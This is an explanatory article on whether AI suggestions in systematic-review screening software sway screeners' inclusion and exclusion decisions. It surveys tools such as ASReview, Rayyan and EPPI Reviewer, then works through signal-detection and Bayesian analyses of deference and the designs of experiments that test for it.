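# Do AI suggestions sway inclusion and exclusion decisions in abstract screening?

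## Abstract screening and the AI cues that screeners see

A systematic review gathers all the research on one question, using a method the team fixes in advance, and combines the findings. The method began in medicine and has spread to education, finance and software engineering. A review takes 67 weeks on average, according to a figure cited in *AISysRev* (Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues, 2026). The largest single workload is abstract screening, according to *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026). This is the first of two stages in which the team sorts the results of its literature search. A screener reads only the title and abstract of each publication (its record) and decides whether the publication should go further. In the second stage, the team obtains the complete papers for the remaining records and applies the eligibility criteria again.

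Screeners increasingly work with software that has already scored the records. They may see the score as a position in a queue, a thumbs-up, a probability, or a decision to include or exclude. Any such sign of the score is an AI cue. A cue to keep a record is an inclusion suggestion, and a cue to drop one is an exclusion suggestion. Screeners might shift their decisions toward these cues, perhaps more readily when the cue is to exclude. How much that would matter depends on what happens later in the review to records wrongly included and records wrongly excluded.

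### Rare records and unequal mistakes

Relevant records are rare because review teams write broad queries to avoid missing any that might qualify. Kataoka and colleagues cite an analysis of 195 registered reviews whose searches returned between 27 and 92,020 records, with a mean yield of 2.94%. In field data from the same paper, the median number of records to screen was 2,928, of which 8% went on to full text and 1% reached the final synthesis. When the share of relevant records, called the prevalence, is 3%, a screener reads about 32 irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one.

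Two measures describe how well a person or a program screens. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of relevant records that the screener keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant records that the screener drops. Suppose a search returns 3,000 records, 90 of them relevant, and the screener reaches 90% on both measures. The screener keeps 81 relevant records and 291 irrelevant ones, and drops 2,619 irrelevant records and 9 relevant ones. The team can correct the 291 wrong inclusions when it reads the 372 kept papers in full, but it does not plan to recheck the 2,628 dropped records, which include the 9 wrong exclusions. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, since a screener who dropped every record would be right 97% of the time.

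*Screenathon 2.0* (Bergmann, Azzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an event at which 27 members of a European health-data consortium screened records together. The group eventually covered 6,950 records and kept 487. A round of corrections removed 88 of these, and full-text checks removed another 206. To find wrong exclusions, the organisers re-examined records that the screeners had dropped, stopping after 20 irrelevant ones in a row. This recovered 17 relevant publications, about one in thirteen of the final 221, which the review would have lost without the recheck. Because the recheck stopped early, at least 17 relevant publications had been wrongly excluded.

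The usual protection is dual independent screening, in which two people screen every record without seeing each other's decisions and then resolve conflicts by discussion or through a third person. Covidence's *Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2025), a guide from a maker of screening software, recommends it because a reviewer's preferences and biases may otherwise influence the selection. SyRF's *Screening*, the manual of another screening platform, describes a default of two screeners and a third person to reconcile their decisions, and recommends single screening only for student projects. Some teams also use a rule that favors inclusion. The "safety first" setting in EPPI Reviewer's *Priority Screening* keeps a record if any screener wants to include it. Under that rule, two screeners who each miss 10% of relevant records would together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but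 seeing the same AI cue could lead both to make the same mistake.

### Tools that put the records in order

The weakest cue is a record's position in the queue. It is the only cue that ASReview, open-source software from Utrecht University, gives in its ordinary mode. ASReview uses active learning, in which a model retrains on the screener's decisions and reorders the remaining records. The software first turns each title and abstract into numbers. The default model, described in ASReview's *AI Models* as ELAS u4, gives a word or two-word phrase more weight the more often it occurs in the record, and less weight the more common it is across the whole collection. Its classifier, a support vector machine, looks for the widest gap between two groups of examples. It learns from the decisions so far and scores every unread record. The screener then judges the record with the highest score, and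 the model retrains. This repeats until a stopping rule is met, such as 50 irrelevant records in a row.

ASReview's *Screening* says the screener sees the title and abstract, buttons for "relevant" and "irrelevant", room for notes and tags, and a link to the paper where the data include one. It mentions no score, rating or suggested label. A setting that the user can turn off displays which model selected the record. This fits the developers' position in ASReview's 2021 documentation that a human makes the decision and "the software merely orders the records".

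It is hard to hide the ranking from screeners who know that the records are ranked. Users of ASReview are told that they will probably see fewer relevant records as they go on, so a screener deep in the queue can guess that the current abstract has a low score. The guess is rough, because the page always shows the highest-scoring record left and displays a strong candidate the same way as the best of a poor remainder. Teams can also change how ASReview picks the next record. A fully random order removes the cue, but also the time saved by ranking. A mixture of 95% top-ranked and 5% random records leaves the screener unsure how any single record was picked.

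The one exception is the validation review, a project type for checking labels that a first screener or a language model has already assigned. It displays the existing label in an information box above the buttons. ASReview's *Validation reviews* describes no way to hide the box, so a team that wanted judgements made without seeing the label would have to set up an ordinary review. Because ASReview can show screeners either an explicit label or only the order of the records, a study that reports only that its screeners "used ASReview" omits the important detail of which they saw.

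EPPI Reviewer, from the EPPI-Centre at University College London, has a similar queue in its priority screening. Its recommended workflow starts in random mode, so that the model learns from a representative sample, and then switches to priority mode. In priority mode, the software gives the record "most-likely to be included" to whichever team member next asks for one (EPPI Reviewer, *Latest Changes (30/09/2025)*, 2025).

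EPPI Reviewer lets users see the scores behind the order in which records are screened. Its guidance on priority screening describes a list where users can look up the probable relevance of records still in the queue. EPPI Reviewer's *Check Screening* adds that scores appear beside unscreened records if users include them in their view options, and that a chart can group the records into ten probability bands. A team that wants its screeners to see only the order must leave the scores out of the view and agree not to consult the list.

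Check Screening uses the same scoring after people have decided. According to EPPI Reviewer's *Latest Changes (12/02/2025)* (2025), it splits the excluded records at random into five parts, trains a model on all the inclusions and four of the parts, and scores the fifth, repeating this for each part. The exclusions that most resemble inclusions rise to the top, where someone can look at them again. These scores cannot have influenced the first decision because they come after it, but they may well influence the decision made on the second look.

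### Tools that rate or judge each record

Rayyan, a widely used commercial platform, attaches a rating to each undecided record. Its help page lists five levels: two thumbs up for "most likely to include", one thumb up, a question mark for "no recommendation", one thumb down, and two thumbs down for "most likely to exclude". The ratings come from a support vector machine that learns from single words, word pairs and the subject headings that medical databases assign. Every review starts without ratings, because Rayyan computes them only after the team has made at least 50 decisions, with at least 5 inclusions and 5 exclusions, and somebody has pressed "Compute Ratings". If screeners keep 8% of records, as in the field data above, the fifth inclusion comes after about 60 records.

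Once computed, the thumbs appear in a column of the reference list. Users can sort the list by a finer internal score that the five levels only approximate, so they see an order as well as a label. Rayyan still computes ratings from the whole team's decisions when Blind Mode hides colleagues' choices. Its help page describes no switch for hiding the ratings, so the sure way to avoid them is not to compute them. According to Rayyan's older guide, a record gets no rating if a collaborator decided on it before the computation. In dual screening, one screener may therefore have judged a record with a thumb beside it while a colleague judged the same record without one.

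Language models produce more detailed cues, because a team can give them the eligibility criteria in plain words and ask for a verdict. In EPPI Reviewer, the user writes a question into the description of a code (a tick-box that people apply to records). The model answers by ticking the box or leaving it empty, and it can also fill in a text field. EPPI Reviewer's *Automated coding (using LLMs)* explains when other people can see the result. The software enters the model's coding under the robot's own name and, by default, hides it if a person has already completed the coding of that record. In comparison mode, the robot's coding counts as "incomplete", a status that EPPI-Centre's *EPPI Reviewer Workshop* (2018) equates with "private".

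A team in normal mode may also run the model first. The help page describes no way to hide the model's coding in this case, so the screener will probably find the boxes already ticked when opening the record. Private coding can also be seen. EPPI Reviewer's *Latest Changes (16/04/2026)* (2026) mentions a "live comparison" on the record's page that shows the available versions of the coding side by side. EPPI Reviewer can therefore hide a language model's coding from the screener, but the team has to choose the right mode and the screener has to leave the comparison closed. The developers recommend language-model coding for evaluation only and advise against using it in real reviews before its accuracy has been formally tested, but they keep adding current models. EPPI Reviewer's *Latest Changes (27/07/2026)* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 terra as additions.

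AISysRev, an open-source research tool, shows language models' verdicts next to the abstract. Each model gives a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 7, and a probability between 0 and 1, so a team using three models has nine values beside every record. Huotala and colleagues intend the grades and probabilities to signal uncertainty, so that people know which records need a closer look. A second view ranks the records by average probability, for rapid reviews in which people read only the top of the list and stop after, for example, ten exclusions in a row. Users can also screen without model input. The outputs appear in the screening window once the models have run, so the simplest way to hide them is to screen first and run the models later.

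The TiAb Review Plugin, a free extension for the Chrome browser, also explains its suggestions. For each record, a language model returns an inclusion probability, a list of reasons and the passages it relied on. Kataoka and colleagues instruct the model "when in doubt, include", which should make its exclusion suggestions fewer and safer than those from a neutral prompt, although they did not test the instruction separately. A person who opens the record for manual review sees the probability and reasons beside the abstract, with the passages highlighted in the text. The highlighting may influence how the screener reads the abstract as well as the final decision, because it marks some sentences as important.

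At the abstract stage, the plugin's Blind switch hides only human colleagues' decisions, so each reviewer sees "only their own decisions and those of the LLM". At the full-text stage, a project setting offers three levels of display. The default highlights passages in a single colour and hides the model's decision, its probability and whether each passage counts for or against inclusion. Kataoka and colleagues say this is to preserve blinding. They describe no such setting for abstracts, where a mistaken exclusion is harder to recover. Here too, a team that wants first judgements uninfluenced by the model must screen abstracts before running it.

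The plugin also lets a team set a probability threshold and accept every exclusion below it. On five sets of records from sepsis guidelines, this excluded between 49% and 88% of the records without manual review. Screeners don't see these records, so AI cues can't influence their decisions about them, and any errors come from the model alone.

Sysrev, another review platform, has perhaps the most intrusive arrangement. Sysrev's *Prefill label answers with the Auto-labeler* describes a project-level setting that makes the auto-labeler fill in the answer fields before the reviewer starts. The reviewer edits any answers they disagree with and then saves. A reviewer who agrees with all of them only has to click "Save", whereas in the other tools they would still have to enter a decision.

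### One record in two interfaces

An abstract from the trial of AISysRev illustrates the difference between an order and a label. Two subject experts among Huotala and colleagues used the tool on 137 new papers while updating their own review of time pressure in software engineering. One abstract, about hackathons, reported as a finding that time pressure was among the things that drive skill development. The experts counted it as a borderline inclusion, to keep for full-text reading, because the paper probably contained some evidence on their question. The language models often excluded it.

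In ASReview's ordinary mode, this record would come up when it had the highest score among those left. The phrase "time pressure" might raise its score, and the vocabulary of education might lower it. The screener would see a title, an abstract and two buttons. After forty irrelevant records in a row, the screener might expect another and read less carefully, but would still have to find the decisive sentence and judge it.

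In AISysRev, the same abstract could come with verdicts from three models. One model might give "exclude", 2 out of 7 and 0.15, and the other two something similar (the numbers are invented for illustration). The screener then has a specific answer to accept or overrule. If the screener accepts the exclusion, the paper leaves the review, and nobody opens the full text that would have settled whether it belonged.

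The opposite error also occurred in the trial. One paper proposed a machine-learning method for classifying annotations in source code and mentioned time pressure only as background, as a cause of badly maintained software. The experts rejected it, but language models frequently misclassified papers of this kind as relevant and gave a plausible explanation. A screener who followed that advice would leave the team with one unnecessary full text to read.

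Huotala and colleagues sorted the 137 papers by how hard they were to judge: 6 easy inclusions, 7 borderline inclusions, 17 borderline exclusions and 107 clear exclusions. They did not measure whether the verdicts shown on the screen changed anyone's mind, but they mention comparing screeners with and without the tool as possible future work.

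## What deference is, and why it might differ between exclusions and inclusions

Deference is a change in a screener's decision toward the AI cue, caused by seeing the cue, whether the cue is right or wrong. Agreement alone does not show deference, because competent screeners who apply the same criteria to the same abstract usually reach the same decision. For example, the two experts who tried AISysRev could have matched the language models on most of the 137 papers without any verdict on the screen changing their minds. To detect deference, a researcher has to know what the screener would have decided without the cue.

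### Agreement without influence

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 records, 50 are relevant (a prevalence of 5%). A screener working alone keeps 85% of the relevant records and 10% of the irrelevant ones. (The randomised trial *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* found a sensitivity of 86.6%, so 85% is realistic.) An AI with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity rates the same records, and its errors are unrelated to the screener's. The screener and the AI agree on 742 records, even though the screener has not seen the AI's suggestions.

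Some experiments report an agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, counted eight such experiments among the 22 they reviewed. They object that the decisions may match only because the person would have reached the same conclusion without the AI.

The switch rate avoids this problem by counting only the decisions on which the person and the AI disagreed at first. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of these that the person changed to match the AI. Agreement and the switch rate can differ a great deal. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people answered alone, then saw predictions from several AI advisers and answered again. When the advisers agreed, between 94% and 99% of final answers matched theirs, depending on the task, but the switch rate was between 65% and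 88%. In a condition with more divided advice, agreement stayed above 50% while the switch rate fell to between 21% and 30%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the same restriction. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own, so the level has no meaning when the two agree. In the example, that leaves 258 records on which deference could occur.

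### Finding out what the screener would have decided

Most experiments get the missing comparison by asking people to decide first, showing them the advice and then letting them revise. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. It gives a switch rate for each person, but in ordinary screening the thumb or verdict is already beside the abstract when the screener starts to read. The switch rate could therefore understate the influence of a cue that comes with the abstract, because people may defend a decision they have already made, whereas a screener who sees the cue first may never form a separate opinion.

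If screeners see the AI's suggestion from the start, their decisions have to be compared with those of other people or with decisions on other records. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a control group without AI. Suppose that 40% of unaided screeners drop a certain record and that the AI suggests keeping it. If only 28% of the screeners who see the suggestion drop the record, the share has fallen by 12 of a possible 40 percentage points, which is an acceptance rate of 30%. This is an estimate for the group and can't identify who changed their mind. The paper also sets the rate to zero whenever the aided group agreed with the AI less often than the unaided group did. This removes chance differences in one direction but keeps them in the other, which would tend to inflate the average rate.

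Randomly choosing which screeners see the AI's suggestions makes those who see them comparable to those who don't. The Utrecht experiments in *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) did this for abstract screening, with one group that received no AI input. Researchers can also randomise record by record, provided that the software stores each suggestion even when it is hidden. They can then compare screeners' decisions on records where an exclusion suggestion was shown with their decisions on records where one was hidden.

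Switching cues on and off for the same person is difficult because people change with practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, distinguish the immediate effect of seeing advice for the first time from a habituation effect, the further change that comes from having seen it on every earlier decision. The two add up to the overall effect of working with advice throughout instead of never. A screener might ignore the first hundred thumbs-down ratings and later stop reading abstracts that carry one, and a short experiment would catch only the early behaviour. Prior exposure to advice may also change how people work without it, so in a session that mixes visible and hidden cues, the records with hidden cues are an imperfect baseline.

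Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials, and only 51 dealt with these dynamics. They propose a design in which some participants always see the advice, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it at staggered times. Their method assumes a fixed algorithm. Active learning breaks that assumption, because a screener who defers early changes the cues that appear later.

Deference can improve or worsen a decision. It becomes over-reliance when a screener follows a wrong AI cue that they would have rejected alone. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the fraction of initial disagreements with wrong advice in which the person switched to that advice. Many other studies use a looser measure. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which ten of their studies applied, any final decision that matches wrong advice counts as over-reliance, even if the person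 had already made the same mistake alone. In the 1,000 records above, about 20 such shared mistakes would occur even if the AI had no influence.

### Thresholds and discrimination

Signal detection theory describes the same decisions in terms of evidence and caution. Each abstract gives the screener an impression of how relevant the record is. Relevant records make a stronger impression on average than irrelevant ones, but the two groups overlap, so the screener needs a threshold and includes only the records above it.

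Two quantities describe the screener. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that relevant and irrelevant records make, in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is the strength of impression that a record needs, measured from the midpoint between those averages. If H is the share of relevant records kept and F the share of irrelevant records kept, then

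d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the screener in the example, H is 0.85 and F is 0.10, so d′ is 2.32 and c is 0.12. If a cue merely makes this screener readier to drop records, c rises and d′ stays put, and the review loses relevant and irrelevant records together. If the cue helps the screener tell them apart, d′ rises.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, measure the effect of each kind of cue on the threshold separately. Compliance is the threshold without a cue minus the threshold after a "signal" cue. Reliance is the threshold after a "no signal" cue minus the threshold without a cue. In screening, compliance corresponds to deference to inclusion suggestions, and reliance corresponds to deference to exclusion suggestions. A value of zero on either measure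 means that the cue had no effect on the threshold. Without the no-cue condition, a researcher would see only the gap between the two aided thresholds and could not tell how much of it came from each kind of suggestion.

### What a rational screener would do

A rational screener should defer to some extent, because the AI's suggestion is evidence of whether a record is relevant. The AI in the example marks 235 of the 1,000 records for inclusion, and 45 of these are relevant. It marks the other 765 for exclusion, and 5 of these are relevant. Before reading the abstract, the screener should therefore put the chance of relevance at 19% after an inclusion suggestion and 0.65% after an exclusion suggestion, compared with 5% without a suggestion.

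Bayes' rule gives the same result from likelihood ratios. An inclusion suggestion is 4.5 times as likely for a relevant record as for an irrelevant one (0.90 divided by 0.20), so it multiplies the odds of relevance by 4.5. An exclusion suggestion is one-eighth as likely for a relevant record as for an irrelevant one (0.10 divided by 0.80), so it divides the odds by 8.

Which suggestion is stronger depends on whether the change in the chance of relevance is measured in percentage points or in odds. The inclusion suggestion raises the chance by 14 percentage points and the exclusion suggestion lowers it by about 4, but the exclusion suggestion changes the odds by a larger factor. Equal treatment of the two suggestions is therefore not the rational standard, and anyone who claims that screeners give exclusions "too much weight" needs to say what the right weight would be.

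Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, show that the best threshold shift depends on the cue's likelihood ratio and not on how serious the errors are. With the figures above, the screener's c should fall by 0.65 after an inclusion suggestion and rise by 0.90 after an exclusion suggestion. A perfectly rational screener using this AI would therefore shift the threshold more after exclusion suggestions. If the AI's two accuracy figures were swapped, the larger shift should follow inclusion suggestions.

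How bad a wrong exclusion is compared with a wrong inclusion does affect where the threshold should start. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2026) treat one wrong exclusion as equal to ten wrong inclusions by default, but leave the actual ratio to the review's stakeholders. At ten to one, a screener should keep any record with more than a 1-in-11 (about 9%) chance of being relevant.

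When the screener would keep a record and the AI suggests excluding it, the record has a 5.3% chance of being relevant. When the screener would drop a record and the AI suggests including it, the chance is 3.8%. Both are below 9%, so a screener who knew only the two verdicts should accept every suggestion to exclude and reject every suggestion to include. If a wrong exclusion were more than about 18 times as bad as a wrong inclusion, the screener should stop accepting suggestions to exclude. Above about 25 times, the screener should also accept every suggestion to include. Real screeners also know which abstracts they found doubtful, and a rational screener would defer mostly on those.

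*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) reports that operators in earlier research commonly moved their threshold in the direction the aid indicated, but by less than the rational amount. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people also adjusted too little to good aids, but they continued to follow worthless ones. A screener may therefore defer too little to an accurate tool and too much to a poor one.

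### A thousand records with and without deference

The effect of deference on a review depends on how often the screener defers and to which kind of suggestion. In the example, the screener and the AI disagree about 11 relevant records, on average over many such reviews. Without the AI, the screener would keep 4.25 records that it suggests excluding and drop 6.75 that it suggests including. Among the irrelevant records, the screener would keep 76 that the AI suggests excluding and drop 171 that it suggests including.

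If the screener gives way to the AI in 30% of all disagreements, they drop 1.275 relevant records after exclusion suggestions and add 2.025 after inclusion suggestions, so the number of relevant records kept rises from 42.5 to 43.25. They also drop 22.8 irrelevant records and add 51.3, so the number of irrelevant records kept rises from 95 to 123.5. The table also shows two screeners who each favour one kind of suggestion.

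| How often the screener gives way | Relevant kept (of 50) | Irrelevant kept (of 950) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 42.5 | 95 | 897.5 |
| 30% of exclusion and 30% of inclusion disagreements | 43.25 | 123.5 | 869.75 |
| 50% of exclusion and 10% of inclusion disagreements | 41.05 | 74.1 | 916.95 |
| 10% of exclusion and 50% of inclusion disagreements | 45.45 | 172.9 | 822.55 |

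The screener who defers more to exclusion suggestions loses the most relevant records of any screener in the table, but also makes the most correct decisions. A team that judged its tool by overall accuracy would be pleased with this result, and would have 22% fewer irrelevant papers to read in full. The screener who defers more to inclusion suggestions finds almost three more relevant records than one working alone, but also lets through 78 more irrelevant papers.

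Hardly any of this comes from better discrimination. The screener's d′ stays between 2.2 and 2.4 in all four rows, while c ranges from −0.21 for the screener who favours inclusion suggestions to 0.25 for the one who favours exclusion suggestions. Meyer and Kuchar's approximation for the best combination of a person and a yes-or-no aid gives a d′ of about 2.9. The screeners in the table fall short of this because they defer at random, as readily when they had good reason to disagree as when they were guessing.

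Guo and colleagues separate two sources of loss, which are following the AI too often or too rarely and following it on the wrong occasions. A screener who gives way to half of the exclusion suggestions drops about 40 records that they would have kept. If all 40 were irrelevant, the review would lose nothing. If they were chosen at random, they would include about two relevant records.

The assumption that errors are unrelated favors the AI. A vague abstract is hard for both a person and a model, so their mistakes probably coincide more often than in the example. The AI would then have fewer disagreements in which to correct the screener, and a rational screener would move the threshold less.

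### Reasons to expect stronger deference to exclusions

Most records are irrelevant, so an exclusion suggestion usually confirms what the screener expects. In the example, 99.35% of exclusion suggestions are right, compared with one in five inclusion suggestions. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) notes that high accuracy can encourage automation bias, the tendency to give automated recommendations more weight than they deserve, because people check a system less once they regard it as reliable. But excluding every record would already be right 95% of the time, so a screener who judges the AI by the 99.35% figure would credit it with accuracy that comes mainly from the rarity of relevant records.

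Exclusion also saves work, since nobody has to read the full paper. Romeo and Conti attribute part of automation bias to the wish to save mental effort, and report that people check less when checking is harder. A single failed criterion is enough to exclude an abstract. If the AI suggests excluding one for the wrong population, for example, the screener has a reason to stop reading. If it suggests including the abstract, the screener still has to consider every criterion.

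*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), a study of factory inspection, suggests that a cue may persuade people that an ambiguous mark is a fault, while the lack of a cue may reassure them that it is not. In its experiments, the AI's false alarms caused few errors, and explaining the AI's output did not increase those errors. With one version of the aid, people missed 43% of the faults that the AI had missed. The paper attributes the low error rate for false alarms to a clearly defined product standard. Eligibility criteria for a review are often less clear, so screeners may be easier to persuade than inspectors.

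Screeners might also defer more to exclusion suggestions because they are less likely to learn of their mistakes. A screener who wrongly follows an inclusion suggestion may hear about it when a colleague reads the full text, but a wrong exclusion normally brings no such correction, so nothing prompts the screener to be more careful with the next one.

### Reasons to expect stronger deference to inclusions

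Review teams usually instruct screeners to keep doubtful records. *Selecting studies* (2022), training material from Cochrane, which sets standards for many medical reviews, tells them to "remove obviously irrelevant studies, but be inclusive". Under this rule, an inclusion suggestion only has to raise a doubt to change a decision, while an exclusion suggestion has to remove one. With a borderline record such as the hackathon abstract in the AISysRev trial, a screener about to drop it might keep it after seeing "include", but one about to keep it would need a better reason than "exclude" to drop it.

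Inclusion is also the safer choice because a later stage can catch a wrong inclusion, as Durham University's *Selection Process* points out. Wrong exclusions get no such check, so a screener who thinks about consequences should resist exclusion suggestions most. This conflicts with the argument about feedback above, and which argument holds may depend on whether screeners are thinking about the whole review or only about the next abstract.

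Laboratory work on alarms lends this side some support. Wiczorek and colleagues had 60 students search blurred grids of digits for a 3, which appeared in half of the images. In the aided blocks, a red or green cue preceded each image. Students who worked with the cues lowered their threshold for reporting a 3 after a red cue, whether 75% or 95% of the green cues were correct. Their use of green cues, however, depended on how accurate the red ones were. When 90% of green cues but only 75% of red cues were correct, the students did not use the green cues, apparently because false alarms had damaged their trust in them. They did use the green cues when 95% of the red cues were correct.

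If this also happens in screening, frequent wrong inclusion suggestions would make people distrust exclusion suggestions too. Only 19% of the inclusion suggestions in the example are right, far below the 75% at which the students stopped using green cues. But the students learned after every image whether they had been right, and targets were as common as non-targets. Screeners seldom get such feedback and see mostly irrelevant records, so they may tolerate wrong inclusion suggestions that would have made the students distrust the cues.

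In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) let 72 students look at an image a second time for a small points penalty. The students re-checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even when both kinds were correct 80% of the time. The difference was larger when the task was described as cancer screening. Wiczorek and Meyer favour the explanation that people are reluctant to miss something, although both kinds of error carried the same points penalty. Re-checking is only a step toward a decision, and the students could still have accepted the cue after a second look. A second look at a grid of nine digits also takes only three seconds, far less effort than re-reading abstracts for days.

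### What a test would have to show

Comparing how much each suggestion changes the share of records kept would mislead, because the room for change is unequal. Suppose that screeners would keep 85% of relevant records and 10% of irrelevant ones without suggestions, and that they give way in exactly 30% of disagreements, whether the AI suggests inclusion or exclusion. On relevant records, exclusion suggestions would lower the share kept by 25.5 points, to 59.5%, and inclusion suggestions would raise it by 4.5 points, to 89.5%. On irrelevant records, exclusion suggestions would lower the share by 3 points, to 7%, and inclusion suggestions would raise it by 27 points, to 37%. An experiment with only relevant abstracts would therefore seem to show stronger deference to exclusions, and one with only irrelevant abstracts would seem to show stronger deference to inclusions, although the screeners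 deferred equally to both.

Dividing by the number of initial disagreements corrects for this. But the same 30% corresponds to a threshold shift of 0.58 after inclusion suggestions and 0.50 after exclusion suggestions, so a small asymmetry on one scale could disappear or reverse on another.

Pooling all the records causes a different problem. About 95% of disagreements over exclusion suggestions concern irrelevant records, so the pooled switch rate mostly reflects those records. Screeners who switched on half of the irrelevant records and none of the relevant ones would have a pooled rate of 47%, while screeners who switched on half of both would have a rate of 50%. Despite these similar rates, the first group would lose no relevant records and the second would lose two relevant records in every thousand.

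Whether a suggestion is right also depends on the record's relevance. An exclusion suggestion is wrong for a relevant record and right for an irrelevant one, and the reverse holds for inclusion suggestions. A fair test needs all four combinations of suggestion and relevance, each with and without the cue. It should compare wrong exclusion suggestions with wrong inclusion suggestions, and right ones with right ones, by measuring how often screeners who would otherwise have made the opposite decision follow the suggestion. If they follow exclusion suggestions more often in both comparisons, the result supports stronger deference to exclusions. If they follow inclusion suggestions more often in both, it supports stronger deference to inclusions. If exclusion suggestions attract more deference only when they are right, screeners may simply be recognising good advice.

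Changing the screening conditions would help identify the cause. If screeners defer to exclusions because eligible records are rare, the asymmetry should grow as prevalence falls. If they defer because excluding saves effort, it should grow with fatigue and shrink when excluding a record takes as much work as including it. If they defer because nobody checks exclusions later, announcing an audit of excluded records should weaken the effect. If deference to inclusions comes from the rule of including when in doubt, it should be strongest on borderline abstracts and when screeners are instructed to keep doubtful records. It should also weaken if the team removes the full-text check, since wrong inclusions would no longer be caught at that stage.

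Ordinary screening produces very few of the cases that matter most. In the example, about four in every thousand screening decisions involve a suggestion to exclude a relevant record that the screener would otherwise have kept, so a researcher would need about 23,500 decisions to collect a hundred such cases. Experimenters can add relevant abstracts, but participants may then notice that relevant records are common and stop expecting the next one to be irrelevant. An experiment with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant abstracts can measure each kind of deference more precisely. However, relevant abstracts are rare in a real review, and an evenly split experiment removes that rarity, which may be part of why exclusion suggestions are persuasive.

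## Controlled experiments on abstract screening

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making*, a January 2026 working paper from Utrecht University, provides the most direct evidence that AI cues change screening decisions. The researchers ran preregistered experiments on three groups, 977 people in all, and found the same effect in each. In two earlier experiments, people also had AI help with abstracts, but neither was designed to measure deference. In one, clinicians chose records with or without assessments from LEADS, a language model for medical literature. In the other, at a Finnish university, a language model rewrote the abstracts without suggesting a decision.

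### Approval, disapproval or no AI input

The Utrecht researchers recruited Western graduate students, Asian bachelor's degree holders, and Western professionals. They randomly assigned each participant to receive AI recommendations, AI disapprovals, or no AI input. Every participant judged some abstracts labelled with a prestigious journal, some with a non-prestigious one, and some with no journal label.

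AI appraisals systematically biased decisions in all three groups and were "a strong and consistent authority cue." Because the assignment was random, this bias is evidence of deference to the AI and not just agreement with it.

The result is also more credible because it was repeated across groups. An effect found only in students might come from their inexperience with research papers. But the "professionals" may not have worked on a systematic review, and a screener who helped write the eligibility criteria has better grounds for overruling an AI than someone who has just received them. Members of a real review team might therefore defer to the AI less than the participants did, at least until they get tired.

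The paper's summary gives the direction of the effect but no inclusion rates, so it cannot show how large the effect is. It also does not compare recommendations and disapprovals separately with no AI input, so it does not show whether one sways decisions more than the other.

A large difference between the approval and disapproval arms would not settle the matter. The table shows three invented results for relevant abstracts, each with a 20-point gap between the arms. Because a disapproval could change more decisions than an approval, the last two columns divide each shift by the share of decisions that the appraisal could have changed (30% for an approval and 70% for a disapproval).

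| Invented result | Kept after recommendation | Kept with no AI input | Kept after disapproval | Deference to inclusion suggestions | Deference to exclusion suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shifts in percentage points | 80% | 70% | 60% | 33% | 14% |
| Equal deference | 76% | 70% | 56% | 20% | 20% |
| Mostly deference to exclusions | 72% | 70% | 52% | 7% | 26% |

A review team should worry most about the bottom row, where disapprovals cost 18 of every 100 relevant records and recommendations recover only two.

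The experiments also included irrelevant abstracts, so the researchers can repeat the calculation for those and get all four combinations needed for a fair test of asymmetry.

An asymmetry is harder to detect than an overall effect because it is a difference between two differences, both measured against the arm without AI input. With arms of equal size, the variance of its estimate is three times that of a comparison between two arms, so a study needs three times as many participants to measure it with the same precision.

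If participants' inclusion rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and the 977 people divide evenly among the arms, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points for recommendations against no input and about 7 points for the asymmetry. Within a single group of 326 people, the margins would be about 7 and 12 points. The researchers could therefore find a clear effect of AI appraisals in every group and still be unable to tell which kind had more influence.

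### When the AI always gives the same verdict

According to the summary, each participant in an AI arm received either only recommendations or only disapprovals. In the recommendation arm, the AI approved both relevant and irrelevant abstracts, and in the disapproval arm, it rejected both. If half of the abstracts were relevant, each AI was right half of the time.

An appraisal that never varies is as likely for a relevant record as for an irrelevant one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a rational screener who knew this would not change their threshold for inclusion. Constant approval can make people more willing to keep records, and constant disapproval can make them more willing to drop records, but neither can help them tell relevant records from irrelevant ones. Any lasting shift is therefore an error, which supports the researchers' use of the word "bias".

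The participants could not know this when they began. They could reasonably assume that the AI was better than a coin toss and give its recommendations some weight on the first few abstracts. Doing so became harder to justify after a long series of identical verdicts. Comparing early and late trials would help separate reasonable initial trust from deference that continues after the AI has proved useless.

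Constant verdicts might also create an asymmetry of their own, because constant exclusion is more believable than constant inclusion. In the earlier example with 5% prevalence, a fairly accurate AI suggested exclusion for 765 of 1,000 records. If the records came in random order, that AI would suggest excluding ten in a row about 7% of the time and including ten in a row about once in two million times.

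A participant who expects few records to be relevant could believe that a tool that always disapproves is working, but would soon become suspicious of one that always approves. If disapprovals prove more influential, this difference in credibility could be part of the reason. The problem would be smaller if participants judged only a few abstracts, since they would have little chance to notice the pattern.

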